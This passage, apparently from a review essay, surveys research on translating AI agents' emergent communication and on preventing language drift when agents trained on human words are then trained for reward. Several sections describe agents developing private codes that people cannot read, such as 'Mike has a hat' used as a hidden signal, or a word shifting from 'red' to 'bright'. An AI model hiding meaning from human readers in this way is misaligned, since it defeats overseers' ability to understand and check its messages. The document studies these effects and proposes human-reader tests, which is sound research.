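Shuffling the symbols within each message preserved 89 per cent of the improvement. Messages about random vectors, which show nothing a person could name, preserved 82 per cent. However, the agents learned to communicate about random vectors in only one of three runs, and messages from the two failed runs made the language model worse.

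A second experiment did depend on the images. The researchers trained a captioning network to predict the agents' messages from photographs, then trained it on 5,000 English captions. The initial training on messages raised its score on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 30.8 to 35.7, compared with 48.0 when the initial training used English captions. The network must have learned to detect something in the photographs that also matters for English captions. But the researchers carried over only the part that processes images, because carrying over the whole network worked less well. The improvement therefore doesn't show that any of the agents' symbols corresponds to an English word.

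### Translating without pairs

Levy and colleagues asked whether a system could learn to translate messages without being told which captions belonged to them. They wanted to avoid paired captions, which might bias the translation. Their agents played with COCO photographs and sent messages of six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. The receiver chose among ten candidates, and the four games differed only in how the researchers chose the nine distractors:

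- In the random game, the distractors came from the whole collection, so a giraffe might appear with a fire hydrant.
- In the inter-category game, each distractor came from a different category, and none from the target's own.
- In the supercategory game, all the distractors came from the same broad class as the target, so a giraffe might appear with a cow.
- In the category game, the distractors were other images of the same kind of thing, such as more giraffes.

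The researchers trained the translation system in three stages. It started as a language model trained on a large amount of English. They then continued its training on the agents' messages and on English captions, so that it represented both in the same internal space. In the last stage, they combined denoising with back-translation. For denoising, they shuffled, removed or blanked out some of the words in a sentence and trained the system to restore it. For back-translation, the system translated an English caption into a message and then tried to recover the caption from it. It also translated real messages into English and back. The system can learn from the differences between the original and the recovered text, so it doesn't need reference translations.

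The captions came from the same collection as the photographs, although the system had no information about which caption went with which message. The messages and captions therefore covered the same subjects in similar proportions, which would seldom be true for agents encountered outside experiments.

The researchers scored each translation against the five human captions of the photograph and kept the best score. They measured overlap in wording with BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100, and ROUGE-L, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also used CLIP to measure how well each translation fitted the photograph.

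| Source of the text | Game accuracy | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Image–text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category game | 71% | 7.41 | 0.361 | 0.180 |
| Supercategory game | 77% | 6.08 | 0.343 | 0.176 |
| Random game | 80% | 6.85 | 0.352 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category game | 78% | 9.21 | 0.370 | 0.191 |
| Untrained agents | 14% | 0.07 | 0.173 | 0.151 |
| Chinese captions | – | 5.65 | 0.356 | – |
| Human English captions | – | – | – | 0.29 |

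The translations scored far higher on BLEU than translations of untrained agents' messages, and slightly higher than translations from Chinese by the same kind of system. The comparison with Chinese doesn't show that the agents' code is easier to translate, because the Chinese system was trained on only about 30,000 captions and made serious mistakes. For example, it translated a sentence about two zebras strolling on grassland as one about a herd of elephants in a green field.

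On the image–text score, the best translations closed less than a third of the gap between the scores for untrained agents' messages and human captions. The differences among the four games were smaller than the reported standard errors of about 0.02, so this score gives no clear ranking of them.

Messages did not become easier to translate as the games got harder, contrary to what Levy and colleagues had expected. The inter-category game had the highest BLEU score, perhaps because its agents had a reason to signal the target's category. The researchers suggest that agents in the category game, where this information is useless, relied on features such as camera angle, background and object size. The supercategory game produced the most varied messages and the lowest BLEU score.

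### What the message contributes

A translation can resemble a caption because the message contained information about the photograph, or because the translation system has learned what captions usually contain. For example, if 70 per cent of photographed objects were red, a system that ignored the messages and always wrote "red" would name the right colour 70 per cent of the time.

The comparison with untrained agents can't distinguish between these explanations. In that condition, none of the word sequences the researchers counted in the translations had appeared in the training text. A system that had only learned to write ordinary captions would have repeated common phrases such as "a man" and "on a", and matched some human captions by chance. So part of the gap between 0.07 and 9.21 may come from the system learning to write captions at all.

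A better test would swap the messages between photographs without retraining the system. If the translation of one photograph's message fitted another photograph almost as well, the system would be relying mainly on its knowledge of captions. Levy and colleagues do not report such a test.

They have separate evidence that the messages carried information about the objects. They took photographs that each showed a single kind of thing, used in the inter-category game, and grouped them by message. For 67 per cent of messages, more than half the photographs belonged to the same broad class, such as animals, and for 23 per cent, more than nine-tenths did. Guessing each photograph's class from its message gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.64 across 12 classes. Some of what the translations got right could therefore have come from the messages.

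The system was less reliable about details. In one translation it added "and a mouse" to a scene with no visible mouse. The researchers suggest that the system padded short descriptions to match the captions it had learned from, which were similar in length. They chose the published examples from the 1,000 translations with the best BLEU scores, but even in these, a woman with a tennis racket became a man, and a black shirt became a blue one.

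In the test games, the agents also seldom produced messages that had not occurred in training. At most 7 per cent of messages were new, and in the category game fewer than 1 per cent were. The system may therefore have learned a translation for each familiar message rather than the meanings of symbols that it could combine in new ways.

When the researchers trained the agents several times with different random seeds, the translation scores for the same photographs were almost uncorrelated between runs. Levy and colleagues conclude that each pair of agents developed its own code. That is probably true, but each code also had its own translation system, and differences between those systems could also explain the low correlation. Either way, someone who had translated one pair's messages would have to start again with the next pair.

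### Translating back to the receiver

Levy and colleagues propose another check for future work. A system would translate the sender's message into English and back, and the original receiver would try to find the target using the back-translated message. If the receiver did nearly as well as with the original message, the English must have preserved the information the receiver needed.

So far, the researchers have measured translation into messages only by comparing the symbols in the translations with those in the correct messages. BLEU was 39.3 for the category game and 14.6 for the supercategory game. But many messages repeat a symbol several times, so a wrong message can overlap considerably with the right one. Giving the translations to the receiver would show whether the symbols that differ matter.

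Recovering a message after translating it into English and back would not show that the English was correct, because the system could use English words as a private code, as natural language autoencoders could. The receiver would then win as often as before, while a person reading the English might do no better than chance. Back-translation training could produce such a code because it rewards the system for recovering its input, although the system's earlier training on English makes some of these codes less likely.

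The check therefore needs a human reader as well. If people could pick the target from the English translation, and the receiver could pick it after the English was translated back into a message, the translation would have preserved the information in words that people understand. Giving people and the receiver translations of the wrong messages would show how often they could pick the target by guessing.

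### When unpaired translation can work in principle

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, analysed when translation without pairs is possible. They were thinking mainly of whales, but their assumptions are general. They compare every candidate translator with an imaginary correct one, such as a mermaid fluent in both English and whale. The analyst has a collection of source texts $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and a prior $\rho$, which gives the plausibility of any English text as a translation. The analyst then chooses the translator $f$ that makes the whole collection most plausible:

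$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{1}{\rho(f(x_i))}$$

This works only if the correct translator is among the candidates and the prior does not rule out any of its translations. The main analysis also assumes that no two source texts have the same translation. That assumption fails if agents have several messages for one English phrase. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch an extension to lossy translation.

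The reason this can succeed is that a wrong translator eventually produces nonsense. In one of their two models, a fraction $\alpha$ of all possible sentences is impossible in both languages. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a translator that gets 50 different sentences wrong has a chance of about $0.9^{50}$, or half a per cent, of never producing an impossible one. With a million candidate translators, the analyst can expect to eliminate nearly all of those that get more than about 130 sentences wrong. This is the idea behind their bound on the share of wrong translations,

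$$\text{error} = O\!\left(\frac{\ln |\Theta|}{\alpha\,\min(m, |T|)}\right)$$

where $|\Theta|$ is the number of candidate translators and $|T|$ the number of different texts in the source language. A language with more different things to say is easier to translate, because it gives a wrong translator more chances to fail.

In their other model, sentences describe relations such as which animal eats which. The analyst can match words by their place in the network of relations, as when a Welsh word that appears twice in one sentence must be "shark" because only sharks eat their own kind in the English text. With $r$ things in the source language, $n$ in the target language, $d$ relations for the average thing and an agreement of $\alpha$ between the two networks, the share of wrong translations is at most a constant multiple of

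$$\sqrt{\frac{r\,\log n}{\alpha^{2}\,m}} \;+\; \frac{\log n}{\alpha^{2}\,d}$$

Collecting more text shrinks the square root but not the fraction after it. If two things have the same relations to everything else, we can't tell them apart, however much text we collect.

The eight-object world is an example. If the agents send A and B equally often, and red and blue objects are equally common, A could mean "red" or "blue", and any collection of messages would be equally plausible under either translation. Unequal frequencies would favour one translation, but it may be the wrong one. Suppose 70 per cent of objects are bright and, independently, 70 per cent are red, and the agents send A for bright objects and B for the rest. Someone who knows only that "red" appears in 70 per cent of English captions will translate A as "red". The translations will match the expected frequencies exactly but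 will be wrong for 42 per cent of objects.

Here the correct translation, "bright", is missing from the list of possible words, so the theory's assumptions do not hold. The analyst cannot notice this from the text. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

Checking whether captions are plausible would seldom expose the mistakes in Levy and colleagues' examples. A system could confuse men with women, or black shirts with blue ones, in every sentence and still write ordinary captions, because men and women both play tennis and shirts come in both colors. Mistranslating the symbol for a person as "zebra" would be easier to detect, because the system would soon describe zebras holding phones. The theory also concerns what the available text can determine in principle, and Goldwasser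 and colleagues note that finding the best translator might take an impractical amount of computation.

### Resembling human language without sharing its meanings

Some researchers compare agents' messages with human language without translating them. *XferBench* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) turned corpus transfer into a benchmark. A small language model trains on a file of messages and then on text in each of ten human languages. The score is the model's average error in predicting that text. The benchmark needs no information about what the agents saw. It resets the part of the model that represents individual words before training on human text, so the model can't carry over what it learned about any particular symbol.

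This makes the benchmark easy to apply to any code, but it can't detect whether the code refers to the same things as human words. If the agents in the eight-object world send A and B equally often, their files have the same statistics whether the messages signal colour or brightness, so the expected scores are identical. Swapping A and B would not change the scores either.

*Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) adjusted the settings of a discrimination game to get the best possible score. Its best languages scored better than all the earlier agent languages compared and better than Hindi, but the other human languages still did much better. The Hindi result is less impressive than it sounds because the method used to split text into units needed more than twice as many units for Hindi as for French, so the model learned from less actual Hindi.

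The successful agents had larger networks, longer training and far more symbols than usual, using about 1,000 of the 10,000 available. Better scores were associated with more varied use of symbols and, more weakly, with success in the game. The agents' most common symbols were more equal in frequency than common words in human languages, and the agents lacked a long tail of rare symbols.

The inputs in this game were lists of whole numbers drawn at random. In the best run, each list had 11 numbers with six possible values each, and the sender described it in 16 symbols. Because the numbers did not stand for anything, a person could not translate such a message.

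## Training agents on human words and keeping the meanings fixed

Translation would be unnecessary if agents used human words. Developers can train agents on human sentences before training them for reward, or alternate between the two. But training for reward may change what the words mean to the agents, which researchers call language drift. Human languages change too, and Brandizzi notes that in both cases speakers adapt to one another's conventions. People who take no part in the agents' training have no chance to adapt, so they may keep reading the words with their old meanings.

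### How "red" can come to mean "bright"

Suppose the agents in the eight-object world learn from people to say "red" or "blue", then play the game in which the distractor always has the target's colour. Signalling brightness instead of colour raises their success rate in this game from a half to five in six. They can do this without new words if the sender switches to "red" for bright objects and "blue" for dark ones, and the receiver follows.

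A word's meaning can start to change by accident. If the receiver tends to pick the brighter object after "red", the sender may learn to use the word for brighter objects, and each agent then reinforces the other's behaviour.

The agents still use two English words equally often, but a person who takes "red" to mean red would win only half the time, whether or not the candidates differ in colour.

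A language model that receives only the text cannot detect this change. It gives each word a probability of 1/2 before and after, so the average log-probability stays at −0.69. A model that also receives the object can detect the change because its average falls, from −0.05 to −1.52 if it gives the correct colour word a probability of 0.95.

Agents can also lose grammar while their words keep their referents. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) mention agents that shortened "is it a cat?" to "is cat?". A fluency penalty would discourage this, even though people can still understand the question.

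### Rewarding fluency and checking against pictures

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured both kinds of drift in a translation game. One agent translated a French image caption into English, and another translated the English into German. Both had first been trained on human translations, mostly unrelated to the captions. The first agent then earned more reward when the second assigned a higher probability to the correct German sentence. This reward did not require the message between them to remain English.

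The researchers tried adding two terms to the reward:

$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{English}) + \beta_{LM} \log p_{LM}(\text{English}) + \beta_G \log p_G(\text{image} \mid \text{English})$$

$p_B$ comes from the second agent. The next term, from a language model, rewards fluent English. The last, from a network that matches captions to images, rewards English that fits the picture. The two $\beta$ values weight these terms.

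The table gives the BLEU scores for both languages, using a language model trained on Wikipedia text.

| Training in the game | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Translation reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Translation and image rewards | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Translation and fluency rewards | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| All three rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

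With only the translation reward, the German improved while the English became much worse. One model used "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the human caption contained "child", although nothing in its training data linked the two words. The second agent could still produce the German word for "child".

The fluency reward restored much of the grammar but not all of the meaning. In a separate test on general text, the first agent reproduced 72 per cent of determiners (such as "the") with this reward, up from 57 per cent, but only 21 per cent of adjectives, down from 32 per cent. In one example, a man's black jacket became "a jacket". Adding the image reward brought adjectives back to 33 per cent, and Lee and colleagues found no cases like "punk" with all three rewards.

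The image reward must be large enough to offset what the sender can gain on the task by misusing words. In the eight-object game, suppose the sender also earns $\beta$ whenever a fixed reader of English can tell the target from an object of the other colour. A sender that uses the words correctly earns $1/2 + \beta$ on average, while one that uses "red" for bright objects earns $5/6 + \beta/2$. Correct use earns more only if $\beta$ exceeds 2/3.

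The benefit of the image reward also depends on the text used for the fluency reward. When the language model was trained on COCO image captions instead of Wikipedia, the English score was 25.05 without the image reward, which was higher than the score with Wikipedia text and the image reward combined. Adding the image reward to the caption-trained model raised the score to 26.24. More relevant text could therefore have prevented some of the drift that the image reward prevented. Lee and colleagues did not test the messages on people.

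### When to use the human examples

Continuing to train agents on human examples can also keep meanings fixed. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, compared ways of combining this supervised training with self-play, in which agents train together for reward. They wanted receivers that could understand an expert speaker of a given language.

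In one game, the receiver had to reconstruct an object with six properties from a six-word message in an artificial language. In the other, it used an English caption to choose one of ten photographs. The agents learned more from a fixed number of examples when they saw the examples before self-play than after.

A smaller experiment suggests why. The researchers used ten words for ten kinds of object and gave the agents examples of only some words. Agents that saw the examples before self-play kept those meanings, then used self-play to assign the remaining words to the remaining kinds. Agents that began with self-play had given every word a meaning before they saw the examples. The examples then corrected some words without changing the others, so several words could end up with the same meaning.

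This can happen with just two words. Suppose self-play leads the agents to say "blue" for red objects and "red" for blue ones. If they then learn only that "red" means red, both words may refer to red objects, leaving no word for blue ones. If they had learned what "red" means before self-play, using "blue" for blue objects would have been the easiest way to win.

In the photograph game, however, agents that finished all their supervised training before starting self-play did much worse than agents that alternated between the two. Performance on the target language usually fell after each round of self-play, but the next supervised round raised it by more than it had fallen. Over time, the alternating agents did better than agents trained only on the human examples.

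The reward and the examples allowed more than one language, so agents trained from different random starting points behaved differently. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 such agents and then trained a single agent to imitate the group, which improved performance further.

The photograph game used a vocabulary of just 100 words. People supplied captions but did not receive the agents' messages, so the results show only how well agents understood human English.

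### Learning from a copy that has drifted

Lu and colleagues wanted to preserve the agents' English without returning to the original human examples throughout training. Their method, seeded iterated learning, starts with an agent that has learned from human data. The researchers copy this agent and train the copy, called the teacher, to earn reward for a while. The teacher then produces messages for many inputs, and the original agent, called the student, trains for a limited time to imitate them. The next teacher starts as a copy of the improved student.

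The limit on imitation matters because the student tends to learn regular patterns before it can memorise the teacher's oddities. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's. In a simpler game, a student that imitated the teacher's full probabilities for too long preserved less of the original language.

In the same translation game that Lee and colleagues used, training for reward alone raised the German score by 11.3 BLEU points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points without lowering the English score. A third method mixed the translation reward with continued training on human examples. Giving the examples little weight raised the German score by 11.8 points but let the English drift. Compared with seeded iterated learning, giving them the most weight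 preserved the English slightly better but left the German score 3.6 points lower.

Imitation should be less effective against a consistent change in what a word refers to. If the teacher always says "red" for bright objects, the student can learn this as easily as the ordinary meaning. In the translation game, a separate network found the right image from the English messages about as often as before, so such changes did not build up enough to affect this measure. But the messages still contained some errors of meaning, particularly with rare words, and the language began to drift again when the researchers stopped the imitation rounds. They did not test the messages on human listeners.

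Later the same year, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) reported in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that agents trained on both self-play and human examples could collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning made human text less probable under the agents' own language model. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

### Choosing among descriptions

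Another way to keep the meanings of words fixed is to stop training the part of the agent that writes them. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained an image captioner on human descriptions and then froze it. For each target, the captioner proposed 20 captions, and a separate reranker learned which one to send. Reward could therefore change which caption was sent but not how the captioner used words.

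The most successful version scored each caption $s$ by

$$\text{score}(s) = p(t \mid s, t, d)\; p(s \mid t)$$

where $t$ is the target and $d$ the distractor. The first factor estimates how likely a receiver is to choose the target after reading the caption. The second is the captioner's probability of writing that caption for the target.

Suppose the captioner proposes "red", "bright" and "circle" for a bright red circle. If the distractor is a dark red circle, a reranker that scores words only by the receiver's success should choose "bright". If the distractor is a bright blue circle, it should choose "red". Reranking makes the messages more useful without changing what either word means.

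The researchers used cartoon scenes and compared a receiver network trained together with the sender to human receivers, who gave 400 responses for each type of sender. This table covers the harder test, in which the two scenes were similar. Guessing would succeed half the time.

| How the sender learned | Trained partner | People |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only, no human language | 0.98 | 0.50 |
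| Human captions only | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Captions, then task reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the captioner | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Captions and task reward together, captions given low weight | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Frozen captioner and reranker (formula above) | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Every method that used the reward to change the captioner made its messages less useful to people than the original captioner's. Some of these methods greatly improved success with the trained partner, so a developer who tested only with agents would have chosen the wrong method. The reranker improved success with people from 0.78 to 0.86.

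Freezing the captioner does not completely fix the meanings. Another version of the reranker, which ignored the probability the captioner assigned to each caption, sometimes sent captions that used "tree" for the ground. Since the captioner had not changed, the reranker must have been selecting the captioner's mistakes.

Agents can develop a private code even from true human captions. Suppose the candidates are a bright red circle and a bright red square. The agents could learn to say "red" when the target is the circle and "bright" when it is the square. The trained receiver would always choose correctly, but a person would have to guess because both words are true of both shapes.

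Lazaridou and colleagues found something similar when the reranker chose among captions that people had written for the target. When only the reranker learned from the reward, the trained receiver chose correctly 88 per cent of the time and people 92 per cent. When both agents' vision networks also learned from the reward, the receiver's success rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88 per cent. In one game, the sender sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. The trained receiver still chose correctly, perhaps because the pair used this sentence for a hat of a particular colour or an image of a particular darkness. The researchers call this pragmatic drift, and a check for grammar or truth would not detect it.

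Keeping the receiver fixed prevents such an agreement. When the researchers trained the reranker with a frozen receiver that had learned from human captions, people succeeded 87 per cent of the time, about the same as before. The version that had sometimes chosen "tree" for the ground improved from 81 to 86 per cent.

### Captions that machines and people read differently

A frozen receiver may interpret English differently from people. Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Communication breakdown*, using ClipCap, a captioner trained on human descriptions, with CLIP as the receiver. The two systems had not been trained together for reward. The receiver had to pick out one frame among ten from the same video scene.

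| Receiver | Human captions | ClipCap captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 16.3% | 50.0% |

Chance was 10 per cent, so ClipCap's captions barely helped people. CLIP's 50 per cent score reflects how the researchers chose the examples, half of which CLIP had answered correctly with these captions. On the full set of 1,872 examples, CLIP found the target 27.9 per cent of the time with ClipCap's captions and 17.4 per cent with human ones.

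The people who wrote captions saw all ten frames, while ClipCap was given only the target. This gave the human captions an advantage, but it doesn't explain why CLIP got more information from ClipCap's captions than people did. Even when the only distractors were the frames closest in time, CLIP chose correctly 48.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent by chance.

Both systems used image encoders from the CLIP family, so small differences in wording may have reflected image features that both encoders detected. Agents in earlier experiments could also exploit similarities between their vision networks, but here the messages looked like ordinary English. Dessì and colleagues did not determine which cues CLIP used, and they tested only one pair of systems.

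Training a captioner for CLIP can help people, which is surprising given these results. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) rewarded ClipCap when a frozen CLIP model could use its caption to pick the target out of 100 images. They then showed people 500 sets of ten similar photographs. People found the target 36.2 per cent of the time with the original ClipCap captions, 47.6 per cent with the tuned ones, and 42.8 per cent with captions written by people.

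Tuning made the captions less like the human examples but more useful to people. The human captions were an easy standard to beat because they came from text attached to images on websites, and many made little sense out of context. One was "digital art selected for the #", while the tuned captioner produced "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". The adjectives most typical of the tuned captions included "red", "green" and "blue", while those most typical of the human captions included "new", "other" and "musical".

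The distractors may explain why the two studies' results differed so much. Dessì and colleagues trained the captioner with random distractors, so CLIP could often find the target from an ordinary visual description. They also removed near-duplicates from the test with people. Video frames from a single scene differ in fewer ways that a short description can capture, which leaves more room for cues that only CLIP can use.

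A caption can also succeed with people without being accurate. In one test, the tuned captioner wrongly described a cartoon character as a bird, but the caption also mentioned a pink nose, which was enough for a person to find the image.

### Messages that are close to English

Some agents send vectors instead of words. In 2024, Li and colleagues introduced LangGround, a method that aligns these messages with a language model's embeddings, the vectors the model uses to represent text. If a message lies near the embedding of an English sentence, a developer can use that sentence as the message's translation.

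But a message can be close to English words without having a clear meaning in English. "Red" and "blue" appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings may be similar. Suppose they are (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.8. An agent that always sends (1, 0, 0) has a similarity of 0.95 with both, although its message carries no information about colour. If it sends (1, 0, 0.1) for bright objects and (1, 0, −0.1) for dark ones, the similarity to both words is still 0.94. A receiver can now distinguish bright from dark, but a person who looks up the nearest word finds "red" and "blue" equally close and learns nothing about brightness.

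A high average similarity therefore doesn't show that people would understand the messages. A better test would give people the English sentence nearest to each message and ask them to choose the target. It should include distractors whose descriptions have similar embeddings, such as a blue object when the target is red.

In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) instead trained agents to act while also learning to produce and interpret descriptions of their observations in a language defined by people. They report that these agents outperformed agents that developed their own codes, worked better with new partners and interacted better with people. People can read such descriptions without looking for a nearby embedding, although the agents could still use a true description as a private signal, as with "Mike has a hat".

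### People and language models as partners

Modern language models can also learn new words from a prompt, without further training. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of models and 15 mixed pairs. The models were copies of Llama 3 70B.

The 27 possible pictures varied in shape, colour and number of shapes. The players first learned invented words, such as "watopo", for 15 of them, and the words had no systematic relation to the pictures. The players then took turns naming a picture for their partner, who had to find it among four. They could change the words as they went along. Each prompt listed the model's current words and whether each had worked the last time.

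Pairs of people improved from 52 per cent success in the first round to 80 per cent in the fourth. People playing with the model succeeded 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Nine of these 15 people thought their partner was human.

The model pairs also communicated reliably, but they reused the same word for different pictures more often than pairs of people did. By the end, 62 per cent of the model pairs' words were unique, compared with 84 per cent for human pairs. The vocabularies of the mixed pairs were more like those of human pairs than those of model pairs in several respects, including word length and variety. The model therefore seems to have adapted to people's preferences more than people adapted to the model's.

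This experiment is closer to the original question than most work on drift, because people and the agent had to understand each other's words. But the model's prompt contained labels such as "orange" and "2" instead of the pictures, so the model started with the human categories and only had to agree on names for them. Its weights also stayed the same, and the invented words had no ordinary meanings to lose. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a language model trained for reward would keep using "red" for red things.
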